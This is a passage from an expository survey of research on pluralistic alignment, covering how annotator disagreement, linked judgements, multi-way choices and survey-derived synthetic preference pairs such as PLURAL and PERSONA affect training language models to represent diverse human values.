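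Errors are easier to identify when labels contradict each other logically. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes such labels and models the remaining disagreement. Helping annotators check facts is another option. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that human annotators assisted by language models matched carefully verified labels more often than unassisted ones, particularly on objective tasks, though some preferences remained ill-defined or differed between people. Written reasons also help, but Xu and colleagues caution that these reasons don't fully separate error from legitimate variation.

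Confusing careless votes with sincere ones causes errors in either direction. Suppose everyone who pays attention picks the correct answer to a factual question, but 20% of annotators click at random. The correct answer gets 90% of the votes, and a soft label limits its reward lead to about 2.2. At β = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would then give the wrong one 10% of the time. Ali and colleagues found that averaging beats majority voting with few raters, but averaging does not remove this problem because it keeps careless votes as well as sincere ones. Yet if a developer treats the four votes for the religious condolence as careless too, the secular reply's reward lead again grows without limit. A fixed rule for all comparisons cannot avoid both mistakes, so a developer needs to verify answers to factual questions and ask the same people some of the contested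 questions again.

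## Knowing which judgements come from the same person

Pooled votes, even perfectly counted ones, cannot show whether people disagree with each other or with themselves. Recall the two towns that both split 60–40 between answers A and B, one because every resident is torn and the other because it is divided into two fixed camps. A second, equivalent question to each resident separates them:

| Each resident's two answers | Torn town | Divided town |
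|---|---|---|
| Both A | 36% | 60% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| Both B | 16% | 40% |

Asking ten residents twice would usually be enough to tell these extremes apart. In the torn town, the chance that all ten repeat their first answer is about 0.1%.

To make this comparison, a developer needs an identifier that links each person's answers. It can be a random number, with no name, age or religion attached. Without it, the developer cannot tell whether a model should learn to serve two camps or whether most people would be happy with either answer.

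### What a second answer reveals

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this example into a general result. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be one person's two answers. Each person has an average answer, and the variance of these averages across people, τ, measures persistent disagreement. The paper proves that

$$\tau = \text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = E[Y_1Y_2] - (E[Y])^2.$$

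This gives 0 for the torn town and 0.96 for the divided one. Equivalently, τ/2 is the chance that two people disagree minus the chance that one person's two answers disagree. Two random residents disagree 48% of the time in both towns. In the torn town, residents contradict themselves just as often, so none of the disagreement is persistent.

Repeated questions can't detect a lack of preference. Suppose that in a third town every resident prefers A one time in five and otherwise has no preference, so that a forced choice is a coin toss. A again gets 60% of the votes (20% plus half of 80%), and 36% of residents pick it twice, as in the torn town. The two towns can be told apart only if residents can abstain. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices identify only the overall lean, that repeated answers add τ, and that an option to abstain adds the share of responses without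 a preference. A developer who wants all three quantities therefore needs both repeated answers and an option to abstain.

The theorem assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying tendencies are fixed. This assumption fails when people remember their first answer and repeat it. If half of the torn residents do this, 48% of all the torn residents pick A twice, and the town looks partly divided. Estimating τ in intermediate cases also takes far more than ten people. With 64 people answering twice, the estimate can have a standard error of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

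People can also disagree persistently because they read the question differently. Saravanan and colleagues say that τ cannot distinguish this from a conflict of values.

### Using linked pairs in training

Knowing which judgements come from the same person can improve a model even when it has to give everyone the same kind of answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary DPO can fail to maximise the average reward across different types of people.

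In one of their examples, three equally large groups compare summaries. The first group gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second gives them 0, 1 and 4, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. The long and short summaries average 1.33 each, and the medium one averages 1. Yet the medium summary beats each of the others with 50.3% of the votes. Under Bradley–Terry, tripling the difference in reward wins far less than three times as many votes, so strong preferences have little extra influence. DPO therefore favours the medium summary, although no group gives it a reward above 1.

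Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward without information about the annotators, however much anonymous data it has. This holds when there are at least two responses, at least two types of people, and choice probabilities that vary continuously with reward.

Their remedy needs only pairs of judgements by the same person. A second model learns to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices. When both choices are the same, the probability is 0.36 in the torn town and 0.60 in the divided one. Subtracting the square of the overall vote share (0.6² = 0.36) leaves 0 for the torn town and 0.24 for the divided one, which is the variance of people's choice probabilities. The method converts this into a variance of rewards and uses it to correct DPO's predictions. Because the second model can learn from pairs of different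 comparisons, no annotator has to answer the same question twice, which reduces the risk that people simply repeat an answer they remember.

The correction is approximate. Shirali and colleagues tested it in a small simulation with 40 prompts and three types of people, where DPO favoured the compromise responses and the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average reward. Their larger experiment, with Llama-3-8B, gave the method more information because every type labelled every comparison. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, but the types were simulated preferences about length, and the researchers redrew the labels until all three types agreed.

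They needed that agreement because, as they prove, with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss of DPO's general form that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. Even then, the average gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they feel strongly. Someone who always picks the shorter summary on a whim counts for more than someone who cares about the subject and finds the choice hard.

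### Choosing among three responses

Asking people to choose among more than two responses can reveal some of the disagreement that doesn't show up in anonymous pairwise votes. Suppose the grieving user could receive a secular, a neutral or a religious reply, and that these score −1, 0 and +1 for religious content. For half of the annotators, a reply's reward is 3 times its score, and for the other half it is −3 times its score. The votes on every pair of replies then split 50–50, as they would if nobody cared about religious content. But when annotators pick the best of all three, only 5% choose the neutral reply, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

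Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same symmetry to prove that one binary choice per person cannot identify how preferences are distributed. In their setting, each response has known features, a person's reward is a weighted sum of those features, and the weights β vary across the population. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, each response in a comparison is chosen 50% of the time whatever β is, so β cannot be recovered even from infinitely many people.

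With three or more responses, a theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012) guarantees that only one distribution of weights fits the choices. It has four conditions:

- The moments of the distribution are finite and do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy).
- The features of each response vary over an open set that includes zero, so the data contain enough different combinations of features.
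- People's weights are independent of the features they see. A developer who showed religious replies mainly to religious people would violate this.
- Each choice set contains at least three responses.

Under these conditions, it is enough for each person to pick one of three responses, without ranking all three. But the guarantee applies only with unlimited data and rewards that are linear in known features.

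The counterexample also fails when each annotator's judgements are linked. In the population above, 45% of annotators would pick the more religious reply in both the religious–neutral and neutral–secular comparisons. If nobody cared how religious the reply was, 25% would. Two linked binary choices are therefore enough to show that a conflict exists, though not necessarily to recover the whole distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues show that binary choices can recover one person's weights exactly if the comparisons are varied enough and the person's choice probabilities are known. The number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features, so a realistic reward model would need many from each person.

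They compared choices between two phrases with choices among three, using three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per simulated user. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which type each person belongs to and training one model per type on choices weighted by those estimates. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposites from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, but accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on the true types, with plenty of data, reached 71% to 77%. A choice among three also contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain may come from that extra information.

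A second test used simulated users, each with 32 linked binary choices, based on surveys in four countries. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO model for two countries and less accurate for the other two, with no difference above three percentage points. Keeping the identifiers made it possible to look for types of user but did little to improve accuracy.

### Which preferences go together

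Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result with a different model of choice. They assume that people's rewards for a set of items follow a multivariate normal distribution. Its correlations describe which preferences go together, such as whether people who like one religious reply also like another. For three or more items, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise votes, but people's picks from every set of three items identify a single combination, once the arbitrary zero point and scale of the rewards are fixed.

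On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the gains were smaller than the theory might suggest. The task was to predict which of two items a person prefers from how they rank four others. Training on best-of-three choices improved accuracy by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points over training the same model on pairs. The resulting model was never more than about 2 points ahead of a simple model that ignores correlations, which does well because some items are popular with nearly everyone.

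Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of items. For the best two-item sushi menu, the simple model picked two kinds of tuna. The model with correlations replaced one of them with sea urchin, a divisive choice that appeals to people who are less keen on tuna, so more people found their favourite on the menu. A developer who has to fit a few viewpoints into one answer faces a similar problem, because the two most popular views may satisfy the same people.

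### How many types a ranking can separate

Researchers often assume that a population consists of a few types, each with its own Plackett–Luce model. This model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks a second from what remains, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) first proved that short rankings cannot always separate such types. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for language models: a mixture of k types over rankings of m responses is not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. Separating two types therefore takes rankings of at least four responses, and three types take at least six.

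The proof uses a special case in which every type rates all but one of the m responses equally. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of the remaining response, so each type is described by only m numbers. With 2k possible types and fewer than 2k numbers describing each, two different mixtures of types must produce the same ranking probabilities.

This limit is compatible with the theorem that three responses are enough, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The limit on m applies to one fixed set of responses whose rewards can take any value. The best-of-three theorem uses many sets of responses and assumes that the same weights explain a person's choices on all of them. For example, if a preference for religious language affects someone's choices among replies about grief, weddings and diets, their choices on each prompt provide evidence about their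 choices on the others.

People also don't always have to rank every response. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that for two types and at least four responses, knowing each person's top three is enough. Top-two rankings combined with pairwise comparisons also work, as do first choices from sets of two, three and four.

Collecting more rankings cannot make up for each ranking being too short. When Li and colleagues simulated three or four types of annotator and used pairwise comparisons, their model matched rankings to types with accuracy close to random guessing, even with 100,000 rankings. They therefore lengthen each ranking with extra responses from a base model, which they place last without asking anyone to judge them. They prove that the types become identifiable if there are at least k extra responses and at least two original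 ones, and if every type gives the extra responses distinct rewards.

That proof assumes that the longer rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which any response can take any position. In the actual data, the extra responses are always ranked last. Nobody has judged them, so they can't add new evidence about how people differ. Even a generated response that expressed a neglected view would be ranked below the existing ones. Li and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that a trained ranking model scored over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones.

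The method did well in their tests. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses by four criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, it assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, against about 27% for methods based on pairs. Accuracy in predicting the rankings was 75.0%, and removing the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%. But the "types" in UltraFeedback are rating criteria, and those in the other test dataset are synthetic personas, so neither test shows that the method can find camps among real people.

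### What to record about each judge

An identifier is useful because of the choices attached to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, proposed an early way to learn from them. PAL places responses in a space where a person prefers whichever is closer to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a weighted mix of K prototypes that the whole population shares:

$$a_i = w_{i1}p_1 + \dots + w_{iK}p_K,$$

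where person i's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Training learns the space, the prototypes and everyone's weights together. For a new person, PAL keeps the space and prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than training a reward model from scratch.

Suppose there are two prototypes, secular at 0 and religious at 1, and a person's weights put them at 0.7. A religious reply is at a squared distance of 0.09 and a secular one at 0.49, so the model predicts that they prefer the religious reply. It also predicts that they would like a mildly religious reply at 0.7 even more. This is sensible for someone with moderate views, but it misrepresents a person who would welcome either a prayer or a frank secular answer and dislikes anything in between. A second version of PAL lets the prototypes vary with the prompt, so a type can be religious about death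 and indifferent to religion in cooking. Chen and colleagues also found that existing datasets had little variety to learn from, because strict rating instructions had trained annotators to agree.

Demographic labels are available before a person has made any choices, which is their main advantage over PAL's weights. But they are a crude guide, since members of every group disagree with each other. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), another paper led by Sorensen, tests an alternative in which a language model reads a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that seem to explain them. A second model then uses the description to predict how that person will rate something new.

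The value profiles contained more useful information than demographic details and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. Grouping people by profile also explained their ratings better than grouping them by the most predictive demographic category. The summary loses some information, but a person can read a profile and object to it, which nobody can do with a list of weights. The paper leaves for future work whether people feel their profiles represent them and which people the profiles describe badly.

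Profiles are still based on choices, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. One annotator picks the religious condolence out of faith, and another picks it because it is shorter. Asking for a reason, as Zhang and colleagues did for many of the comparisons in Community Alignment, could distinguish the two annotators after a single judgement, where choices alone might take dozens. Reasons could also show whether persistent disagreement comes from values or from different readings of the question. But people who form a preference on the spot can make up a reason just as quickly, so reasons are not a perfect record. The value-profile results don't show whether training on explanations works, because those profiles summarise ratings.

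### Choices made in play

Paid annotators may choose differently from people who are enjoying themselves. For *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected choices from unpaid players. (This Microsoft team is separate from the Xu and colleagues who wrote about disagreement as an end in itself.) The dataset records 44,226 decisions by 8,167 users in six interactive stories written by GPT-4o. At each turning point, a player usually picked one of four options for what should happen next. The dataset stores all the options and an anonymous user identifier that links each player's choices.

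Xu and colleagues used the first 80% of each player's decisions for training and tried to predict the rest.

| Method | What it uses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Which players chose which options | 37.7% |
| Most popular option | Other players' votes | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 with history | The story and the player's past choices | 34.2% |
| SASRec, a recommender system | The order of the player's past choices | 34.1% |
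| GPT-5 without history | The story | 30.9% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 25.4% |

The first row is the main evidence that players have stable individual tastes, but it is weak evidence. Matrix factorisation got about 110 more of the 8,293 decisions right than the popular choice, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. For players who had tried at least two games, matrix factorisation did slightly worse than the popular choice (36.8% against 37.8%), even though there was more evidence of these players' tastes. Players made about five decisions each on average, so most histories are too short to infer much from.

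Xu and colleagues call the language models' lower scores an "Engagement Gap" and suggest that training pushes models towards majority tastes. But a model that accurately predicted the majority's taste would have matched the second row. GPT-5 (2025) received a player's history but not the other players' votes, so the comparison partly reflects the information each method received. Including the history raised GPT-5's score by about 3 percentage points.

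Accuracy was also lower for players whose only history came from a different game, at 29.1% compared with 38.9% for players with history from the same game. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences depend heavily on context. Early decisions may explain some of the gap, because a player with no history in the current game is probably near its start, where even the most popular option was right only about 30% of the time.

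These choices probably do not reveal values in the sense that matters for pluralism. A player who starts a fight in a science-fiction story may want excitement, or just be curious about what happens, without approving of violence or wanting an assistant to recommend it. The players were also volunteers from an Xbox testing programme who played in English. Their choices are good evidence of what this audience finds fun, but a model trained to maximise that could become compulsive to use rather than representative. Xu and colleagues warn against using the data for addictive design.

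The format is still useful because each record contains a person's choice among several options and links it to their other choices. The identifiability results depend on both features. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice among four options into three preference pairs for DPO. A developer who does this should keep the original record, because separate anonymous pairs would lose both features.

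### Predicting a person and representing a population

Most of the experiments with linked data measure how well a model predicts individual choices, which is different from how well it reproduces the spread of opinion. If 60% of a population prefers A and 40% prefers B, a model that has no information about the individuals predicts best by always answering A. It is right 60% of the time, but the total variation distance between its answers and the population's is 0.4. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches the population's distribution, but its answers match a randomly chosen person's only 52% of the time.

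Adding up even perfect predictions would show only the tastes of the people in the dataset, such as the players in *Rushes*. To draw conclusions about a country, a developer would need a representative sample or suitable weights. For a single question, anonymous answers from a representative sample would work just as well.

To represent whole people across several questions, a model needs data that links each person's answers. Suppose 60% of a city's residents support car-free streets and 60% support higher parking charges. The share who support both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A model that samples each answer independently will match both totals, but its answers will support both policies 36% of the time, whatever the true share is. Only linked answers show which views residents hold together, which a model needs in order to answer consistently as one resident.

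## Preference pairs written from survey answers

Unlike most preference datasets, large social surveys contain representative samples with each person's answers linked. The Integrated Values Survey (IVS) combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Interviewers typically questioned at least 1,200 people per country face to face. PRISM, by comparison, includes nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

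A survey answer doesn't show which of two responses someone would prefer. Knowing that a person rates family as "very important" is little help in advising them when their parents object to a job abroad. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate Llama adapter for each of ten cultures directly on World Values Survey answers, then had every adapter judge whether texts from every culture were offensive. If the adapters had learned something specific to their cultures, the Korean adapter should have done best on Korean texts, and likewise for the others.

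On a score that equals 1 when each culture's own adapter always does best, the Llama adapters reached 0.76. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the local norms that apply to them, raised the score to 0.89. The same addition raised the score by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen models, so these results only suggest that concrete situations help.

*PLURAL*, which Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues at Cornell University released in 2026, uses language models to rewrite each person's survey answers as requests for advice. Each request comes with one response that the person would presumably prefer and one that they would reject.

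### From one respondent to 205 pairs

One published example starts from a Brazilian woman in her fifties who has a lower secondary education and lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people.

Agarwal and colleagues first decided which survey answers to use. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience. They dropped groups about perceptions of fact, such as whether elections are fair, and personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. Two researchers labelled the groups separately and agreed on 80% of them. After discussing the rest, they kept 41 groups.

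The woman is one of 100 people they sampled from Brazil to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They did the same in 19 other countries. In simulations, samples of 100 stayed within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the national mix 99% of the time. This result covers only demographics, and the share of 100 people who hold a particular view still has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

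A language model then received the woman's demographic details, one group of questions and her answers. It was instructed to write a question she might ask an AI model about a specific situation, a preferred response in line with her answers, and a rejected response that argues for the other side. In the example, her coworkers are considering an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred response advises her to stay out of the strike and report the dangers through official channels, while the rejected one argues for joining. The example omits her survey answer, which presumably expressed reluctance to strike.

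These drafts were short, so a model expanded each into a fuller, more persuasive response that kept the same position. The expansion left traces in the preferred response, which refers to "the position you've shared" although the woman's question states no position.

All the text is in English, and the researchers chose at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to vary the style. Each person has 205 pairs, one for each of five situations in 41 question groups. For 2,000 people that makes 410,000 pairs, fewer than the roughly 500,000 the paper reports.

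The woman who answered the survey never saw either response. Someone who tells an interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike might think differently after a second accident at work. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 random pairs and found that 49 matched the direction of the person's survey answers, but this doesn't show which response the person would choose. They also found occasional mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

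### How much of the survey survives

To test whether the pairs still reflect people's values, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the country of each of 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the synthetic pairs, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the synthetic pairs, they converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the rejected response from the preferred one, and averaged the differences for each person. The subtraction cancels local details that appear in both responses, such as a place name.

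The preference pairs evidently retain a good deal of information, but some of it may not come from the survey. The model that wrote the pairs also had each person's country of residence and could have drawn on general ideas about Brazilians or Japanese people. Swapping survey answers between countries before writing the pairs would show how much the answers contribute.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the distances between respondents from the same country before and after the rewriting. The two distributions differed by only about 5% of the average distance. However, the researchers had first divided the distances in each dataset by that dataset's average, so this test would not detect whether the rewriting had moved everyone closer together by the same factor.

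### Training models for five countries

Agarwal and colleagues next used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of the five countries, with 17,400 to 18,884 pairs per country. They tested the models against GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society on nine dimensions, such as how much it rewards individual performance, accepts unequal power or plans for the future.

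The test has 900 dilemmas, 100 per dimension, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7. A model's error is the gap between its average score and the country's GLOBE score, averaged over the nine dimensions. Because the training data come from a different survey, a model can't do well by memorising answers.

Training reduced the error for all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), and every reduction is statistically significant. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which is not significant. Listing the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt often failed to help, even though those scores are effectively the correct answers. Two Qwen models trained on the Brazilian pairs improved less, by 6.7% and 6.0%.

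The models are further from their targets than the percentages suggest. The India model's error against India's GLOBE profile fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, which is still almost twice the average distance between two of the five countries' profiles (0.49).

The five trained models are also very similar, differing by 0.09 on average. The India model's error fell by 0.36, so most of that improvement probably comes from a shift that all five models share. If another country's model is 0.09 from the India model, its error against India's profile is at most 1.03, still 21% lower than the original Llama's. The models may share this shift because Llama's default values differ from those of all five populations in similar ways, so data from any of them would move it in a similar direction.

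That would be an improvement, but it is not the same as learning to answer like people in India. Agarwal and colleagues do not report a direct test, such as scoring each country's model against the other countries' profiles, much as Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every adapter on every culture.

### Real answers against invented people

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model could write equally useful pairs without a survey. They selected about 1,300 descriptions containing the string "india" from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic character descriptions, and put them through the same two writing stages.

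| Training data for the India model | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All 18,096 pairs from survey answers | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, the survey-based pairs reduced the error more than twice as much as the persona-based pairs. This is the best evidence that the survey adds something beyond the writing method, though it comes from one country and one model. The personas may also have been a weak comparison, because a plain search for "india" would match "Indiana" too, and the paper mentions no further filter.

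The survey supplies questions as well as answers. Its 41 groups steer every pair towards a conflict of values, whereas a persona might lead to a request about almost anything. A stricter comparison would give the model the same survey questions and the person's country, but have it guess the answers. If the resulting pairs worked as well, the benefit would come from the survey's choice of subjects rather than from people's actual answers.

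### Synthetic pairs against human choices

Community Alignment, the human preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with more varied candidate responses, covers two of the five test countries. Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama on its Indian and Brazilian parts, using only prompts that annotators had written themselves. There were more human pairs than synthetic pairs, with 53,988 against 18,096 for India and 32,648 against 18,157 for Brazil. The model trained on synthetic pairs still had lower GLOBE error for both countries. Human data gave a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil.

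The researchers then recruited 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. Each person read ten dilemmas, each with two answers in random order, one from the *PLURAL* model and one from another model, and chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose the *PLURAL* model's answer.

| Evaluators from | Against the original Llama | Against training on Community Alignment |
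|---|---|---|
| India | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Brazil | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.52 (not significant) |
| Japan | 0.71 | not available |
| Overall | 0.66 | 0.57 (not significant) |

The synthetic data therefore has a clear advantage over human data only in India. With 37 Indian and 35 Brazilian evaluators in that comparison, the overall figure is compatible with no difference. For each comparison, the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This makes differences easier to see without favouring either model, but the probabilities then describe cases where the models differ sharply, not ordinary requests.

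The comparison also does not isolate the effect of who made the judgements. *PLURAL*'s pairs argue opposite sides of a personal dilemma in English, and the test dilemmas have much the same form. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four replies to whatever they had asked, often in another language, and could prefer one because it was clearer or shorter. The synthetic pairs reflect values more clearly partly because their instructions asked only about values. A fairer test would have people in India choose between *PLURAL*'s own responses, then compare training on their choices with training on the synthetic labels.

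### Differences between countries that training loses

The five models also differ from one another much less than the countries do, with an average distance of 0.089, about 18% of the 0.494 between the countries' real profiles. When Agarwal and colleagues used SFT on the preferred responses instead of DPO, this share rose to 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. They conclude that the pairs contain more variation between countries than DPO preserves.

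The fairer comparison is 18% against 23%, because the DPO models also had one pass. The measure counts any difference between models, whether or not it brings a model closer to the right country, and the paper gives no GLOBE error for the SFT models. SFT may therefore produce models that are more distinct without being more accurate.

DPO can exaggerate majorities, which could explain some of the loss. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 90% in another would put family before career, and that the original model is evenly divided between the two answers. At β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, the ideal DPO model gives the family-first answer at least 98% of the time in both countries, so the 30-point difference shrinks to at most 2 points. The test also hides the size of majorities because, like Ali and colleagues' evaluation, it uses only each model's most likely answer.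 The GLOBE results are therefore evidence only about steerable pluralism, not distributional pluralism.

All five models began as the same Llama, so they failed to acquire differences rather than losing any. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, observed a loss of existing differences. They used SFT to train six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each model then answered survey questions as a person of a given country, age, class and education.

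Fine-tuning brought the answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of real people, on a 100-point scale. But the average difference between the answers for people from different countries fell from between 17 and 32 points to between 4 and 10, compared with 37.9 among real respondents. Real people used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.1 and 1.7. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "not very much". So SFT doesn't fix flattening, even though it did slightly better than DPO on *PLURAL*.

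A simulation can score well on standard measures of fit and still distort the differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) examined simulated survey populations from four models, using three prompting methods and two groups of survey topics. The method that most often scored best on these measures also flattened the differences between countries the most, for every model and both groups of topics. Other simulations can exaggerate the differences and still receive similar scores. Developers should therefore report the distances between country models alongside each model's error.

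### Earlier synthetic people

*PLURAL* starts from real people's opinions, whereas an earlier dataset, *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), starts from their demographics and invents the opinions. Castricato and colleagues wanted a testbed in which anyone could try a new training method and have the same "users" judge the results, which is impossible with human annotators who are no longer available.

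"PERSONA: A Reproducible Testbed for Pluralistic Alignment" builds 1,586 personas from individual US census records. It adds personality traits at realistic rates, draws core values and quirks from a hand-picked list, and uses GPT-4 to fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle. It selects 3,868 PRISM prompts likely to divide opinion. For each pair, GPT-4 answers the prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrites its answer to suit that persona. The rewritten answer counts as preferred and the original as rejected. The dataset has 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 pairs in total.

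This design makes the labels very clean. When GPT-4 later played the personas and judged the pairs, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. But the rejected response is always generic, so a model could learn to prefer tailored answers without learning much about which values go with which person. *PLURAL* avoids this by including responses that argue for each side.

Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas, four people to each. Cohen's kappa between their choices and GPT-4's was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the participants were playing a role too. If they and GPT-4 share the same stereotype of a retired farmer, they will agree about what the farmer prefers, even if real retired farmers would disagree. The researchers warn about stereotypes and note that the personas represent only the US.

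### Do synthetic preferences carry over to real people?

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on fictional users helps a model personalise answers for real people. Their method shows the model a few of a person's past choices along with each new question. They trained the model on synthetic choices from 1,500 fictional profiles. Fifty real people then chose between responses to nine questions and judged personalised answers to 11 others. They preferred the personalised answer to the original model's answer 68% of the time, and to the answer from a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time.

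Synthetic preferences can transfer to real people, at least for everyday advice such as travel tips. Singh and colleagues left out questions about values because they feared personalisation could amplify biases. In a separate experiment that used human data from PRISM for both training and testing, their method correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for a method that pools everyone's preferences. This result supports their method, but not the use of synthetic data.

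The invented users are also more decisive than real people. When a profile did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a matching detail to the profile. Before this step, repeated choices for the same profile were nearly random, with an entropy of 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.69. Afterwards the entropy was 0.13. Adding these details helps a model learn, but it removes the ambivalence that leads real annotators to contradict themselves.

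Simulated choices often match human ones poorly in direct comparisons. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) covers 78 tasks in which people chose between designs. The simulated distribution differed significantly from the human one in 44% of the tasks, and the most popular option was the same in only 53%. The simulated choices were usually spread more evenly than the human ones, so a developer can't correct the error just by adding variety.

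Results for ratings are somewhat better. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports that models given an annotator's demographic profile produced ratings that agreed moderately with human ratings. The best way to combine human and model ratings varied between datasets, so there is no general method for filling gaps in a human sample.

Newer models are not necessarily better at simulating a public that disagrees. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that the kind of reasoning models learn from tasks with checkable answers made them worse at predicting disagreement between annotators. Asking conventional assistants to think step by step improved their predictions.

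### Stereotypes, averages and harmful majorities

Agarwal and colleagues accept that a model which defaults to the typical views in a user's country risks stereotyping the user. Each pair does follow the answers of a real respondent, including those who disagree with most of their compatriots. This defends the dataset well, but it is a weaker defence of the country models, because each one learns from a mix of 100 people's pairs.

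The human evaluation does not settle the matter either, because the researchers asked evaluators what is typical in their country. An evaluator with a stereotyped view of their own country would reward a model for sharing it. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30, so many of them were guessing at the values of people unlike themselves. One Japanese evaluator remarked that the country emphasises harmony, while they personally care more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which answer better matched each evaluator's own values, but left those results out because the samples were too small to represent a country. Those results would still have helped to show whether people want the answers they consider typical.

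One objection is that countries are too coarse a target. Agarwal and colleagues reply that country averages are only one option and that the dataset's individual profiles allow others. The objection has force, because Zhang and colleagues found that the countries in their survey hardly differed in the replies people chose, while individuals within each country differed a great deal. This is compatible with the classifier's success at recognising people's countries from their survey answers, because small differences across many questions can add up. Suppose that two countries split 60–40 and 40–60 on each of 41 unrelated questions. Guessing a person's country by which country's majority they side with more often would be right about 90% of the time. Yet country would be a poor guide to any single answer, since 40% of people in each country would side with the other country's majority.

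Harmful views are the hardest case. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the pipeline generates persuasive advice supporting that view. Agarwal and colleagues reply that they do not impose their own values on the data, and they leave such conflicts to others working on alignment. This is reasonable for a record of public opinion, because removing unwelcome answers would make it inaccurate. But anyone who trains an assistant on the pairs first has to decide what to do with the harmful ones. Otherwise, a woman asking for career advice could be told that men have more right to a job, if most people in her country hold that view.

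In the GLOBE test, the models' scores for gender egalitarianism changed little on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's existing safety training may have prevented a larger change. If so, the limits on a country model's answers depend on decisions that Llama's developers made for other reasons.

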